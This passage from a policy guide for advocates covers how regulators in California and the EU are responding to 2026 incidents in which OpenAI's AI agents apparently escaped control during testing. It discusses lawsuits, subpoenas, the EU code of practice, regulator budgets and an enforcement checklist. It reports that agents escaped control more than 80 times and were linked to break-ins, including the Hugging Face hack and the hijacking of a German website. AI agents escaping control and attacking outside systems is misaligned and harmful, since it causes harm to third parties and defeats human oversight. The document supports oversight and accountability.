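California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI under laws much older than S.B. 53. In September he announced an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. He filed the suit on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and that the testing is a public nuisance.

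According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty would be:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000 for each defendant

Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled, so the total could be far higher. The suit's more important requests are for an order changing how OpenAI tests its models and for any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

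The state also says OpenAI has been slow to hand over information. In its complaint, it describes the company's replies to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has been transparent, and it has published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. Mission Local reports that the independent investigators agreed to look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, even though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. A lawsuit is slow and expensive, but it lets a judge decide which documents the company must produce.

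Other officials have used general powers. The Federal Trade Commission was examining the leading laboratories for dangers to consumers, and Iowa's attorney general was leading a group from 15 states that sought information from OpenAI, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The group included Texas and Utah, which have no frontier AI law. Advocates in states like these can take evidence to the attorney general without waiting for a new statute. The California Department of Justice has invited anyone with information about such incidents to submit it, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

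### Repairing and defending the law

The incidents also led Governor Newsom to order California agencies on 18 September to recommend changes within two months, including a kill switch like the one in the bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

The agencies' recommendations went further than what most advocates had asked for a year earlier. The state would set baseline safety standards instead of letting companies choose their own, and independent assessors would check models during training as well as before release. Companies would report more kinds of incident, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency or cap the use of AI to design its successors. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), agencies are also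 speeding up work on two new laws, S.B. 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and A.B. 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

Most of the other recommendations would need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could ignore them. Advocates would do well to find a legislative sponsor for each one quickly, and to ask for the wider definition of an incident first. OpenAI has publicly called for strengthening S.B. 53, so it would find that change hard to oppose.

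Companies can also ask judges to strike down parts of a law. The most worrying precedent for S.B. 53 is a 2024 ruling in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California social media law. Those parts made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, which the court found probably forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them. If a company challenged S.B. 53 on the same grounds, the state could reply that a safety framework describes the risks of the company's own product and takes no political side. Advocates can support that reply with a brief showing how officials or customers have used the disclosures, which is another reason to collect examples from the first year.

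### How the EU wrote its code of practice

Nearly 1,000 people and organisations, including developers, academics, civil society groups and national officials, took part in drafting the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. Independent experts chaired four working groups. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and finished in July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

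Formally, anyone could comment, but the model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. The workshops had a practical purpose, since the chairs needed to know what developers could actually do. Civil society groups could have asked for equivalent sessions, or for the minutes.

The code changed in important ways after the first draft, so advocates needed to follow the later drafts too. The second listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess, while the third made assessing it optional. Safety groups did better, because the final code requires independent outside evaluation of those models, although a developer can avoid it if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

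Companies that sign the code can more easily show that they obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that hasn't signed must still meet the Act's duties and convince the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

Technical standards have been a weaker point. Companies need them to comply with the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, but the European standards bodies fell behind schedule. In November 2025 the Commission cited the delay when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The proposal would postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. It would also put the AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose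 model. It would not delay enforcement of the duties on frontier developers. Because unfinished standards gave opponents of the high-risk rules a respectable reason for delay, campaigners have good reason to take part in standards committees.

### The EU's powers and its first cases

Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

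The summer's break-ins gave the Commission a reason to use these powers early. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, met a panel of scientific advisers on 9 October, and the AI Office then asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Each company received two requests and replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

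On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the law covers only models already on the market, whereas OpenAI was testing at least one it had not released. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Article 55 of the Act gives the Commission a stronger argument, because it requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers arising from development as well as from use. The Commission could argue that a company offering other powerful models in Europe should have foreseen what its experiments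 might do.

Evidence of harm in the EU would support either argument. The Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected European organisations, and Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local. A European advocacy group could look for other victims and help them send their records to the AI Office. The Commission may also need political support, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

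### How many models, and how many people to examine them

| Body | Resources | Power to demand access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | About $15 million a year; the June federal draft would have raised this to $100 million | None; it relies on agreements with developers |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work on AI | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | None; it relies on agreements with developers |

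The Commission's office has the strongest powers, but its staff also promote AI research and innovation. CAISI has agreements with five developers to test models before release, according to CSIS. Any of the developers could refuse to renew its agreement.

Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026, but analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That is a rise of at least 170 over three years:

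170 ÷ 3 = about 57 new models a year

CAISI would have about $260,000 per model on its present budget, even if it did nothing else. It would have about $1.8 million per model on a budget of $100 million. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Office has far more models to cover. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 above that threshold by June 2025.

The job is easier than these averages suggest, because many of the models will be well behind the frontier by then and need only a brief check. A regulator could spend most of its money on the few that set new records. Even so, a company that only just counts as very large under the FRONTIER Act spends the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget in less than two days. A levy of 0.1 per cent on the AI spending of five such companies would raise about $17 million a year and more than double CAISI's budget. The law should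 fix the rate so that the agency never has to bargain with the companies it tests.

Money alone won't get enforcement agencies experienced staff. By the time the Carnegie study came out, one of its writers had joined Cal OES, another had joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, had gone to OpenAI. In November 2025, Bonta's office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Advocates could ask at the next budget hearing how many of these hires have started work. They could also press for salaries outside the normal civil service scale and for technical staff on loan from universities.

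### Telling a working rule from a paper one

A campaigner can check five things to see whether a law is likely to change what companies do: a named official, a deadline, access, a penalty and a first enforcement action. The table shows these for California's and the EU's rules as of early December 2026.

| What to check | S.B. 53 | EU AI Act, for the riskiest models |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the named official? | Rob Bonta for penalties; Jonathan Snow for incident reports | Henna Virkkunen, with the AI Office |
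| What is the deadline? | 15 days for most incidents, from an undefined moment of discovery | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| What can officials see? | The company's documents; more if a subpoena succeeds | Documents and the model itself |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What was the first enforcement action? | No fine reported; the OpenAI lawsuit rests on older laws | Information requests; formal investigations planned |

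Naming an official lets legislators question that person in public, as Bauer-Kahan did with Snow. Deadlines should bind the government as well as the companies. S.B. 53 sets deadlines for developers to report but none for the state to respond, so a warning could go unread. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests appointing someone to rule on what a company may withhold when access is disputed.

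A penalty should be large enough to affect a company's decision about releasing a model. For OpenAI, a court order delaying its next model would matter far more than a single $1 million fine, which would be trivial. The White House Accord does not meet this standard because it has deadlines but no legal penalty.

The first enforcement action is hard to interpret, because a fine for a missing form shows that an official is paying attention but not that anyone has examined a model. A long period without enforcement could mean that companies are obeying the law or that nobody is checking. To tell the two apart, campaigners can ask each regulator every year how many reports it received, how many it followed up and how many inspections it began without a complaint. California will have to provide some of this information from January 2027, when S.B. 53 begins requiring Cal OES to publish an annual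 summary of the incident reports it receives, with the companies' names removed. If the first summary contains no incidents from a year in which OpenAI alone admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, legislators will have good evidence that the law's definition of an incident is too narrow.
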